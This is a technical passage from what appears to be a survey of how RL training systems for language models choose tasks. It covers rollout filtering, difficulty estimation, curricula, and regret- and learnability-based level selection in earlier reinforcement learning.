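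The comparison with the original schedulers doesn't isolate the quality of the estimates, because FADE also changed how some schedulers worked. The original GVM distributes rollouts according to estimated reward variance, while the FADE version uses a different score. The FADE version also replaces GVM's extra measurement rollouts with training rollouts. In the DAPO filter, FADE adds a selection step before any rollouts.

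Duncun and colleagues report a budget of 1.44 million rollouts for every method, but the settings they list (450 steps, 256 tasks per step and an average of eight rollouts per task) give only 0.92 million. With those settings, a run makes 115,200 task visits, fewer than the number of tasks in the pool, so some tasks are never visited. This favours an estimator that can predict the difficulty of unseen tasks. I expect its advantage over per-task trackers to be smaller on a small pool that training revisits a dozen times, as in the MATH experiments.

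The main results are for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Duncun and colleagues also tested 3B and 7B models with GVM and GRESO and reported gains of 2.1 to 2.8 points. These gains are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about much larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

FADE gives schedulers a predicted pass rate p and a score for each task. The score is the chance of a mixed group at p, which is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, plus a bonus for uncertainty. Duncun and colleagues introduce the score as the expected chance of a mixed group, but uncertainty about the pass rate lowers that chance. Suppose a task's pass rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. A group of eight would be mixed 57% of the time at either rate, compared with 99% of the time at the average rate of 50%.

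The same holds for any uncertain task, because the chance of a mixed group is a concave function of p, so its average over several values of p is less than its value at their average. The correct second-order term is therefore negative. The derivation in the paper's appendix takes the term's absolute value and describes the result as optimistic exploration. The bonus is best understood this way, because it makes the scheduler more likely to select tasks whose difficulty is uncertain, which wastes some groups now but improves later estimates.

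With groups of eight, the bonus is also largest at predicted pass rates of 12.5% and 87.5%, where it is about six times as large as at 50%. This contradicts Duncun and colleagues' claim that it favours tasks near 50%. A task the policy has never tried has a log-odds variance of at least 1. At a variance of 1, a task with a predicted pass rate of 90% scores 1.91, while one at 50% scores 1.21. A scheduler that ranks tasks by this score would start with unseen tasks that it expects to be quite easy or quite hard.

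Removing the bonus lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with both GVM and GRESO. It didn't change the accuracy of the predictions, because Duncun and colleagues measured that on a recorded run. Some exploration seems to help, but they didn't compare the bonus with a simpler method, such as the random draws in MoPPS.

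## Rules for choosing the next tasks

A training system needs a rule for using difficulty estimates to choose the next batch of tasks. It can filter its pool once before training, discard uninformative groups of rollouts after generating them, or pick tasks at every step before generating anything. Filtering after generation uses fresh results but wastes the discarded rollouts. Picking tasks before generation avoids much of that waste, but it relies on estimates that may be wrong or out of date.

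### Filtering the pool before training

An, Xie and colleagues (2025) from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance compared three versions of the DeepScaleR task pool on a 7B model for their training recipe, *POLARIS*. Removing the tasks that the model solved in all eight attempts cut the pool from 40,000 tasks to 26,000 and improved results. Removing every task that it solved in more than four of the eight attempts left 19,000 tasks and hindered training. The recipe therefore drops tasks that the model always solved but keeps those it never solved.

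Training then makes more tasks easy, so at the end of each stage POLARIS also drops tasks with accuracy above 0.9. In a group of eight rollouts, only a perfect score exceeds 0.9. A model with an 80% pass rate on a task gets all eight rollouts right 17% of the time, so a filter based on a single group will discard some tasks that are still useful.

More rollouts make the filter more reliable but take a lot of compute. In *AdaCuRL*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of rollouts by measuring difficulty in two rounds. They sampled five answers for each of about 100,000 problems and sorted the problems into three difficulty groups. They then drew 10,000 problems from these groups, sampled 100 answers for each, and removed those with pass rates below 5% or above 95%. This took about 1.5 million rollouts, compared with ten million for sampling 100 answers to every problem. The first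 round was rough, since only 53 to 72% of the problems in each group still belonged there after 100 answers.

Filtering tasks only once doesn't reliably speed up training. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed tasks with solve rates of at most 10% or at least 90% and trained with PPO, which learns its baseline instead of using a group average. In five of six comparisons, the filtered run needed more steps than the unfiltered run to reach the same accuracy, although each comparison used only one run per method.

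Removing easy tasks can also stop helping. In *POLARIS V2* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4B model stopped improving after about 300 steps, and filtering out easy tasks brought no obvious gain. The team had trained the model to underline its intermediate results, so they could count how many of these a failed rollout shared with a correct one. Training on tasks where the two shared few results led to stagnation. When the team removed those tasks and trained for another 200 steps, accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition rose from 85.6% to 89.5%.

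The proposed explanation is that steps common to both rollouts receive a positive advantage in one and a negative advantage in the other. These advantages cancel, which concentrates the update on the step where the reasoning went wrong. If that is right, it is one reason tasks with the same pass rate differ in value.

### Discarding groups after generation

Dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*, is the best-known rule for filtering tasks after generating rollouts. The system generates 16 rollouts for each task, discards tasks whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling new tasks until it has 512 with mixed results. Adding this rule raised a 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any component. But Yu and colleagues added it after four other changes, so the result doesn't show what dynamic sampling would achieve alone.

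The rule can waste many rollouts. Suppose a batch needs 512 mixed groups, each round samples 512 tasks, and 48% of the groups are mixed. Two rounds give about 490 mixed groups, so the system needs a third, which leaves about 225 too many. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a school mathematics model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, reports generating three to nine times as many samples as each batch needed. The developers saved the surplus mixed groups for the next batch. These groups came from a slightly older policy, but correcting for this made little difference.

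*DAPO* counters that the extra sampling needn't slow training much, because the longest rollouts determine how long a round takes. This applies to extra tasks within a round, but each additional round has to wait for its own longest rollouts. Training curves can also hide the wasted sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that they usually count only the steps that update the policy, and the number of sampling steps may be five times higher.

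Dynamic sampling discards groups whose rollouts all get the same reward. These groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update, so discarding them doesn't change the update's average direction. Dynamic sampling makes the update less noisy by filling the batch with useful groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for narrowing training to tasks of medium difficulty, but that bias comes from giving every task the same number of rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* changes this by giving hard tasks more.

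*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection. It proves that on hard tasks, the filter increases the average advantage of incorrect answers much more than that of correct ones. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 5%, the average grows by a factor of about 3.3 for incorrect answers and 1.0 for correct ones. The paper concludes that the policy mainly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen. But the factors differ only because the average for incorrect answers no longer includes the zeros from all-wrong groups. In each remaining group, the advantages of correct and incorrect answers still add up to zero, so the filter doesn't change the balance between them.

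Bae and colleagues tested stricter filters that keep only groups whose pass rates fall within a set band. Each step used 16 tasks with 16 rollouts per task. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Pass rates kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | – |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |
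| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | – |
| Above 0 | 24.9% | – |
| Above 0.2 | 25.9% | – |
| Above 0.4 | 23.8% | – |
| Below 1 | 24.2% | – |
| Below 0.8 | 24.8% | – |
| Below 0.6 | 25.8% | – |

All the balanced bands beat training without a filter, and all the skewed ones did worse. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which is puzzling because those groups carry no information about correctness. The additional rewards for format and language may have given them some signal, but chance probably played a part too. Solving one more of the 30 AIME problems raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points, so the small differences among the three narrowest bands mean little.

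Narrow bands also reject many suitable tasks because of sampling noise. With 16 rollouts, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts only groups with seven, eight or nine successes. It rejects a task with a true pass rate of 0.5 45% of the time, compared with 2% for the band from 0.2 to 0.8. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the narrowest band needed the fewest updates to overtake unfiltered training, but filling its batches required so many rollouts that training took longer overall.

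### Spending rollouts in two stages

Pilot rollouts reduce this waste by testing each task with part of its budget. AERO, from Zhang and colleagues' *Train Less, Learn More*, has a shared budget averaging 16 rollouts per task and first generates eight for each. If all eight fail, it generates two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. If fewer than half succeed, it keeps all successes and only some of the failures.

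In some groups, all answers still receive the same reward. AERO compares these rewards with a smoothed estimate of the pass rate instead of the group mean. If all eight answers in a group fail, the estimate is 1/10, so each answer receives a small negative advantage. This makes all eight answers less likely but provides no information about which came closest to being correct.

AERO used 48% less compute than GRPO with a 1.5B model and 47% less with a 7B model, and final accuracy was slightly higher. Much of the saving came from updating the policy on about 4.6 rollouts per task instead of 16. The share of tasks with at least one success rose by 26%.

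According to a survey by Gholipour et al. (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, VIGOR allocates rollouts according to the reward variance in a few initial attempts. Pilot-Commit uses pilot results from one step earlier, and DUET applies a cost-weighted Neyman rule to a running variance estimate. In survey statistics, Neyman's rule makes each group's sample size proportional to its standard deviation, with an adjustment for cost. A task with a 50% pass rate would get 2.3 times as many rollouts as one with a 5% pass rate and the same cost per rollout. AERO and *Reinforce-Ada* instead give hard tasks more rollouts. This is suitable when the system still needs to find a first success, whereas Neyman's rule is suitable when the goal is precise averages.

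### Choosing tasks before generation

A scheduler that already has estimates can skip tasks without any pilot rollouts. GRESO skips tasks at random and is more likely to skip those that seem uninformative based on their past rewards. Because the skipping is random, no task is excluded permanently. For example, such a rule could halve a task's chance of selection after each consecutive unanimous group. After three such groups, the chance would be an eighth of its original value, and one mixed group would restore it.

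Such a rule needs past results. The early rollouts that build up this history count toward the training budget, even if many of them give no learning signal (*ThinkPrior*, 2026).

Bandit algorithms balance using good options against learning about uncertain ones. Koyluoglu's curriculum applies a bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling to bins of tasks with similar difficulty. Suppose 60 of 100 past groups from one bin were mixed, and two of five from another. The algorithm draws a plausible rate of mixed groups for each bin and picks the bin with the higher draw. It would pick the second bin about 18% of the time, despite its lower average, because five groups are too few to estimate its true rate precisely. If that bin turns out to be poor, the algorithm will pick it less often as results accumulate.

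AdaRFT, Shi and colleagues' method, moves a single target difficulty up or down. Before training, a separate 7B model attempts every task 128 times, and the percentage of failures becomes the task's difficulty. Each batch contains the 1,024 tasks closest to the target T. After the batch, the system updates the target:

T_new = T + 50 × tanh(2 × (R − 0.5))

R is the average reward, and T_new has to stay within the pool's range of difficulties. If the target is 40 and the policy solves 62% of the batch, the target rises by 50 × tanh(0.24) = 11.8, to 51.8. If the policy then solves 44%, the target falls by 6.0, to 45.8.

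The target works much like the ability estimate in an adaptive test. Because the difficulties come from a fixed model, the target also tracks the policy's progress. But the method relies on one number, so it can't represent a policy that is strong at algebra and weak at geometry.

Shi and colleagues compared AdaRFT with plain PPO on two models and three difficulty distributions. PPO needed 27 to 72% more steps to reach the accuracy that AdaRFT had reached partway through training, and its final accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points lower. A target reward of 0.5 worked better than 0.2 or 0.8 in the one setting where they varied it. All results come from single runs.

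The time savings exclude the initial scoring. Scoring a pool of 10,000 tasks took 1.28 million rollouts, whereas 100 training steps with one response per task take about 100,000. Reusing the scores would spread this computation over many runs. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings are an alternative that requires less computation. Their correlation with the success rate was only −0.32, but a curriculum based on them still beat plain PPO.

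### Why a batch needs a spread of tasks

An adaptive test can present the single most informative question each time because it updates its ability estimate after every answer. A training system, however, usually selects dozens or hundreds of tasks before it has any of their results. If it takes the tasks that score highest for informativeness, it will favour those whose scores are too high by chance, and many of the selected tasks may resemble each other.

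Similar tasks make a batch less representative of the pool. A batch's average gradient differs from the pool's average, and the difference shrinks as the number of independent tasks grows. If the gradients of 64 tasks deviate from the pool's average with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging them reduces this error only as much as averaging about nine independent tasks would. A batch of near-identical geometry problems could have maximal reward variance and still be a poor guide to what would improve the policy overall.

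In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of spread directly. They trained language models to use software tools on 2,550 tasks in 51 simulated environments. Each environment includes a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a program that checks the result. EnvSched fills half of each 64-task batch with tasks that it predicts will have high reward variance. The other half goes to environments and tasks that the policy has seen least. The table shows a 4B model's results on three tool-use benchmarks after 200 steps, averaged over three seeds.

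| Selection | Mean reward variance | Environments per batch | BFCL-v3 | τ-Bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.032 | 36.5 | 28.8 | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| High variance only | 0.044 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Coverage only | 0.036 | 51.0 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 56.7 |
| Half of each | 0.043 | 46.0 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 58.0 |

Selecting tasks only for variance gave the highest variance but hardly improved on random selection. Selecting for both variance and coverage kept nearly all of that variance and added two to three points on each benchmark. This is good evidence that a batch can be poor even when its tasks are informative, at least when the tasks come from very different environments. Coverage may help less with a pool of similar mathematics problems.

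### Failures of selection and their remedies

A task with a wrong reference answer looks like a very hard one, so methods that give hard tasks more rollouts will waste many of them on mislabelled tasks. In POLARIS, if all eight rollouts on a task fail but an earlier one succeeded, the system can put that earlier answer into the group. This keeps the signal from a rare success, but if the reference is wrong, the earlier answer may be an error that happens to match it, and the policy will keep learning from that error.

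Examiners find faulty test items by their low discrimination, which means that strong candidates do little better on them than weak ones. A training team could do the same by running models of different strength on its task pool and inspecting the tasks that the strongest models fail as often as the weakest. None of the schedulers in this section does this. EnvSched checks for the opposite error, in which the policy is rewarded without completing the task properly. It replays suspicious sequences of actions and removes the task if they still earn the reward.

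**Lost skills.** A policy may get worse at tasks it no longer practises. This problem does not arise in testing, where ability is assumed to stay constant. AdaCuRL starts with the easiest tasks and keeps them as it adds harder ones. Li and colleagues found that the average reward had fallen in 1,048 of 5,528 revisits with a 3B model and in 790 of 5,854 with a 7B model. These counts are weak evidence of forgetting, because rewards also fall by chance. With eight rollouts per visit, a task with a constant pass rate of 80% would show a decline in 37% of revisits.

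In their ablation, training only on the newest tasks lowered average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 43.8% to 41.7% for the 3B model and from 32.3% to 31.1% for a 1.5B model. But keeping all the old tasks takes up a lot of training, since they make up three quarters of the final pool when there are four equal difficulty groups. Testing the model regularly on a fixed set of tasks would show which skills are declining, so the system could bring back only the old tasks that train those skills.

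A filter may remove tasks that the policy could solve later. After one round of AdaCuRL, Li and colleagues sampled five new answers for each problem in five of their datasets. The number of problems with at most one correct answer had fallen from 32,020 to 23,741. They readmitted problems that had become solvable and trained for a second round, which raised the 3B model's average from 43.8% to 45.2%. Some of this gain may come from the additional training.

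Remeasuring the pool resembles recalibrating a test's item bank. Methods that need less compute keep every task available and revisit each one occasionally. Bae and colleagues' system takes the least-visited tasks first, MoPPS makes random draws, and FADE gives a bonus to tasks with uncertain difficulty. EnvSched's high-variance half excludes tasks without recent progress, but its coverage half can still select them.

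**Overused tasks.** A selection rule can keep choosing the same few tasks. AdaRFT always takes the tasks closest to its target, so if the target doesn't move, the next batch contains the same tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest drawing tasks at random from around the target but didn't test this. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses tasks with high reward variance and mixes them with fresh ones. Its accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, but the two later converged.

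Tests limit how often an item appears to prevent leaks, and the Sympson–Hetter method does this by setting a ceiling. In training, the risks of repeating a task are memorisation and wasted practice. EnvSched lowers a task's score gradually instead of setting a ceiling, multiplying it by 1/√(1 + c/c₀), where c is the number of earlier selections and c₀ is a constant. The score halves when c reaches three times c₀, but a task that remains much more informative than the others can still be selected. EnvSched also limits how many times in a row it can select the same task.

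**Narrow topics.** The most informative tasks may all come from a few topics. In the EnvSched experiment, selecting only for variance covered fewer environments than random selection. Content balancing in tests solves this with topic quotas, and EnvSched similarly sets quotas for environments. It also penalises tasks that resemble those already in the batch. Yang and colleagues didn't test the quotas, the similarity penalty and the exposure discount separately, so their results support only the combination.

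A training system needs a floor on how often it selects neglected tasks as well as a ceiling on popular ones, because the ceiling alone doesn't guarantee that neglected tasks are selected. EnvSched, for example, reserves half of each batch for coverage, and those 32 places are enough to visit each of its 2,550 tasks once every 80 steps. With a pool of 150,000 tasks, a full round would take about 4,700 steps, longer than most of the runs in this report. A large pool therefore needs floors for topics instead of individual tasks, together with a predictor that can apply results from one task to related tasks.

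Ability estimates and item response models are the clearest examples so far of methods that training has borrowed from adaptive testing. Environment quotas follow the same logic as content balancing, and exposure discounts follow the same logic as exposure limits. But none of these schedulers uses Sympson–Hetter probabilities or saves the most discriminating tasks until the ability estimate is precise, as a-stratified tests do.

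### What developers say they do

The largest developers have published little about how they select tasks. *DAPO* stated in March 2025 that OpenAI's blog post on its o1 model and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key details of their training. The more detailed recipes come mainly from Chinese companies and academic teams, and most of these recipes use simple filters.

According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of several systems, including Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Zyphra's ZR1-1.5B, measured pass rates before training and removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. Li and colleagues describe Kimi k1.5's curriculum as a handcrafted schedule that doesn't respond to the model's results. ByteDance's *DAPO* and NetEase Youdao's *Confucius3-Math* filter tasks after the model has generated responses to them.

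POLARIS filters tasks before training and between stages. Instead of using dynamic sampling, it replaces the zero-variance groups in a batch with copies of mixed groups. An and colleagues say that this matches DAPO's benefits without extra rollouts. The copies keep the update from shrinking, but they add no new information. If half of a 64-task batch has no variance, the policy still learns from only 32 tasks, while dynamic sampling would have found 32 more.

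## Learning progress, regret and learnability in earlier reinforcement learning

Before language models, researchers who trained agents in games and simulated worlds also had to choose tasks that the policy could learn from. They scored tasks by how fast performance was changing, how far the policy fell short of the best possible return, or the variance of the reward, which they called learnability. In this work a task is usually a *level*, such as one maze layout, and a program can often generate as many levels as needed.

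Four imaginary tasks, each with a reward of 0 or 1, show how the scores differ. The policy always solves the mastered task. It solves the half-solved task 50% of the time, up from 40% at its last visit, and can still improve. No policy can solve the impossible task. A new coin flip decides each reward in the random task, whatever the policy does. If the half-solved task has a discrimination of 1, its item information is 0.25, while the other three tasks have zero. Reward variance is 0.25 for both the half-solved task and the random one.

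### Learning progress

The change in pass rate since the last visit is 0.10 for the half-solved task and zero for the others, so learning progress selects the same task as item information. It doesn't need calibrated discrimination, because a task whose pass rate doesn't depend on ability shows no progress when ability grows.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to networks that learn to predict sequences. Its simplest measure, prediction gain, is the fall in the network's loss on a batch from training on that batch. A network can lower its loss on a batch of coin flips by memorising them, so prediction gain can be positive when there is nothing to learn. Self prediction gain avoids this by measuring the fall in loss on a fresh batch from the same task. Graves and colleagues also considered measuring progress on the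 final target task, but this tends to be very noisy, and early in training the task is too hard for the network to improve on.

A bandit algorithm called Exp3.S then chooses the next task. It keeps a weight for each task and adds the measured progress to the chosen task's weight, divided by the probability of having picked that task, to compensate for rarely chosen tasks being measured less often. It also moves a little weight between tasks at every step, so a task with a low weight can be chosen more often once the network is ready for it. In some experiments, this halved the time needed to reach satisfactory performance.

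Matiisen and colleagues brought learning progress to reinforcement learning in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), which scores a task by the slope of its recent returns. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, extended it to levels described by continuous numbers, such as the height and spacing of stumps on a walking track. Their method, ALP-GMM, finds the most similar level that the policy tried earlier and takes the absolute difference between the two rewards:

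absolute learning progress = |r_new − r_old|

It groups the last 250 levels into clusters with similar settings and progress. It samples 80% of new levels from these clusters, favoring those with the most progress, and picks the other 20% at random. It uses the absolute value of progress because a policy can forget. If the policy's pass rate on a mastered task drops from 100% to 60%, the absolute progress is 0.4, and the task returns to the curriculum.

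Portelas and colleagues tested this with simulated two-legged walkers, measuring the share of 50 kinds of track that each walker could cross efficiently. For a short-legged walker, which can't cross most tracks, ALP-GMM reached 14.9% and RIAC, an older learning-progress method, reached 8.6%. Random selection did significantly worse than both. A hand-made curriculum that started with the easiest tracks did best, at more than 20%. With normal legs, the hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps and then fell back, probably because the walker forgot how to cross tracks that the curriculum no longer included.

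Portelas and colleagues argue that a curriculum based on intermediate difficulty can get stuck on tasks where performance stays mediocre, whereas one based on learning progress ignores them. This holds if the change in performance is measured exactly, but not if the measurement is noisy. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the pass rate p is constant, two single rollouts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the measured absolute progress averages twice the reward variance. On the random task it averages 0.5, the same as on the half-solved task. Averaging many absolute differences doesn't help, because taking the absolute value stops positive and negative noise from cancelling. RIAC partly avoids this by summing rewards before taking the difference. The walking tasks also give a graded reward, which should be less noisy than a coin flip.

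Even with eight rollouts per visit, the random task shows an average apparent change of 0.20. Detecting a real rise from about 50% to 55% at two standard errors takes roughly 800 rollouts before and 800 after. Learning progress also lags, because it requires two visits and measures improvement that has already happened. A new task has no history, and a task the policy has just mastered can keep a high score because the earlier result dates from when the policy still failed.

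### Regret and PAIRED

*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the policy's return. It is 0.5 for the half-solved task and zero for the mastered one. It is also zero for the impossible and random tasks, because no policy could do better on them. But regret differs sharply from item information on a solvable task that the policy never solves, where regret reaches its maximum of 1 although the policy has no successes to reinforce.

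PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a level designer to maximise regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a three-player game. The designer builds a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try to solve it. The designer's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, which serves as an estimate of regret, while each agent maximises its own return. Earlier adversarial designers tried to make a single agent fail, which led them to build impossible levels. PAIRED's designer gains nothing from an impossible level because both agents fail.

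If the three players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its strategy alone, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist. If both agents solve a task half of the time, the estimated regret is zero, even though a perfect policy would always succeed. In a car-racing simulation, the designer exploited the antagonist's particular strengths and produced increasingly simple tracks. The protagonist ended up driving worse than an agent trained on random tracks.

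### Prioritized Level Replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) took a simpler approach. A random generator supplies levels, and PLR selects which of them the agent should play again. It uses the value network, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy to predict future reward. Each level's score is the average size of the network's prediction errors during the agent's latest attempt. On levels at the edge of the agent's ability, returns keep changing, so the predictions are often wrong. On a level the agent always fails, the network soon learns to predict failure, so the errors are small.

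PLR ranks the levels by score, and also tracks *staleness*, the number of episodes since the agent last played each level. The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / (sum over all levels) + ρ × stalenessᵢ / (total staleness)

where β controls how strongly the rule favours the top ranks and ρ is the weight on staleness. Here is an example with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1:

| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Share from score | Share from staleness | Replay probability |
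|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 48% | 5% | 44% |
| 2 | 20 | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| 3 | 30 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 140 | 12% | 70% | 18% |

The fourth level overtakes the third because its score is old and may no longer be right. β = 0.1 worked best on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. This setting gives the top-ranked level 99.9% of the score-based share, so PLR replays it almost every time until a new score changes the ranking.

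The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. PLR's average test return was 128% of the return with uniform sampling, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. Sampling by Matiisen and colleagues' slope of returns reached only 103% and significantly lowered the return in one game. PLR improved results only when it used both the score and staleness. In two maze environments, it moved from easier to harder levels without being given any information about their difficulty, although in the harder environment it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order.

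### Approximating regret

Prediction error differs from regret, and calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on every level, which is usually unknown. In their work on adversarial design, Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed two estimates of regret. *Positive value loss* averages only the errors in which the agent did better than predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

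The next table gives these scores for the four tasks, assuming that each task has a single decision and that the value network predicts the average return correctly.

| Score | Mastered | Half-solved | Impossible | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item information | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact learning progress | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact regret | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward variance (learnability) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
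| Absolute learning progress from single rollouts | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| PLR's prediction error | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The exact quantities all distinguish the half-solved task from the random one, but none of the scores that a system can compute from a few rollouts does. In this setting, positive value loss equals reward variance. A success occurs with probability p and exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, while failures count as zero, so the average is p(1 − p).

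Jiang and colleagues also changed how PLR trains. Their robust version plays newly generated levels only to score them, and updates the policy only on replayed levels. They made this change because, in theory, a policy trained partly on random levels may do better on ordinary levels but worse in its worst cases. They prove that at equilibrium the policy's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most twice the range of returns times the share of random levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the levels are random, this bound is 1. Regret can't exceed 1 in that setting anyway, so the theorem is informative only when the random share is smaller.

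On 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, agents trained with Robust PLR drove significantly better than those trained with PLR, although Robust PLR updated the policy on only half of its rollouts. In mazes, both versions outperformed PAIRED with less than a tenth of its training steps. Choosing among random levels was more effective than training a designer to create them, at least where random generation produces enough interesting levels.

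### When regret cannot fall further

A policy that minimises worst-case regret can still be bad at most tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the reward is 1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. The agent can only guess, which gives an average reward of 0, while a policy that was told which maze it was in would get 1, so the regret of 1 can't be reduced. Ordinary mazes in the same pool give 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent never learns to solve the others.

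The T-mazes are a version of the random task in which each level has a fixed coin-flip outcome that the agent can't see. Regret is zero if the coin is flipped again on each attempt, but large if the outcome is fixed. Item information would be zero in both cases, provided that more able agents aren't better at guessing.

Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the highest regret. It then holds the policy's behaviour fixed in situations that occur on those levels, and looks for the highest regret among levels the agent can tell apart from them. It repeats this several times. Beukman and colleagues tested ReMiDi on a game with 64 levers, where some levels show the correct lever and others hide it. Rewards are ten times larger when the lever is hidden, so guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret on levels that show it can't exceed 2. Robust PLR, using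 exact regret, trained almost only on levels that hide the lever, and then failed even on levels that show it. ReMiDi played perfectly on levels that show the lever and matched Robust PLR on the others.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. Their algorithm must also determine whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of levels, which is hard outside small simulations. Still, the examples show that a policy can't always close a large gap between its return and the best possible one.

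### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, asked whether the usual estimates of regret find levels that an agent can learn from. Following earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, they defined learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and justified it as the chance of success times the room for improvement. They tested the regret estimates on an agent trained with PLR in JaxNav, which simulates a wheeled robot navigating around obstacles with a laser range sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and computed the estimates on each.

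MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to solved levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value network, which cannot predict returns well because the robot sees too little of its surroundings. This fits the calculation above, in which positive value loss equals p(1 − p) only if the predictions are accurate.

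The levels each method stored for training show the consequences. The figures are averages over training, and learnability can be at most 0.25. ACCEL is a variant of PLR that makes small random edits to high-scoring levels.

| Stored levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
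| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The regret-based methods stored levels that were hardly more learnable than random ones, and the agents could already solve most of them.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures the success rate p directly. By default, it pauses training every 50 updates, runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with PLR, ACCEL and training on random levels in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, and in JaxNav with one robot and with four. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules also vary, they compared it with PLR and training on random levels.

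They evaluated robustness by running each agent on 10,000 random but solvable levels, finding the small percentage on which it did worst, and testing it again on those. The second test is needed because an agent can do badly on some levels by chance. SFL did better on these worst levels in all three single-agent domains. But over all 10,000 levels, the methods had similar average success rates in JaxNav with one robot, and most also performed about equally on Minigrid's hand-designed mazes. With four robots, SFL clearly outperformed the others on both hand-designed and random maps, while the regret-based methods did no better than random selection.

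Other tests support the conclusion that the score was the main problem. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL improved both methods. In JaxNav, selecting levels by exact regret matched SFL only when the choice was limited to solvable levels. Without that limit it did badly, because Rutherford and colleagues computed regret as 1 − p, which is highest on impossible levels. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than p(1 − p), though it still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Moving the score's peak from a 50% success rate to 60% gave the best results in JaxNav, while a peak at 99% gave poor ones.

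SFL relies on fast rollouts. Minigrid can run 25,000 levels in parallel in about the time it takes to run a few hundred, so finding learnable levels took 2.2 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the training that followed. Language model training can't do this, because generating rollouts is already its slowest part. SFL also applies only to levels with deterministic dynamics and a success-or-failure reward, which excludes the random task. In a deterministic level, differences between attempts come from the policy's choices, which training can change.

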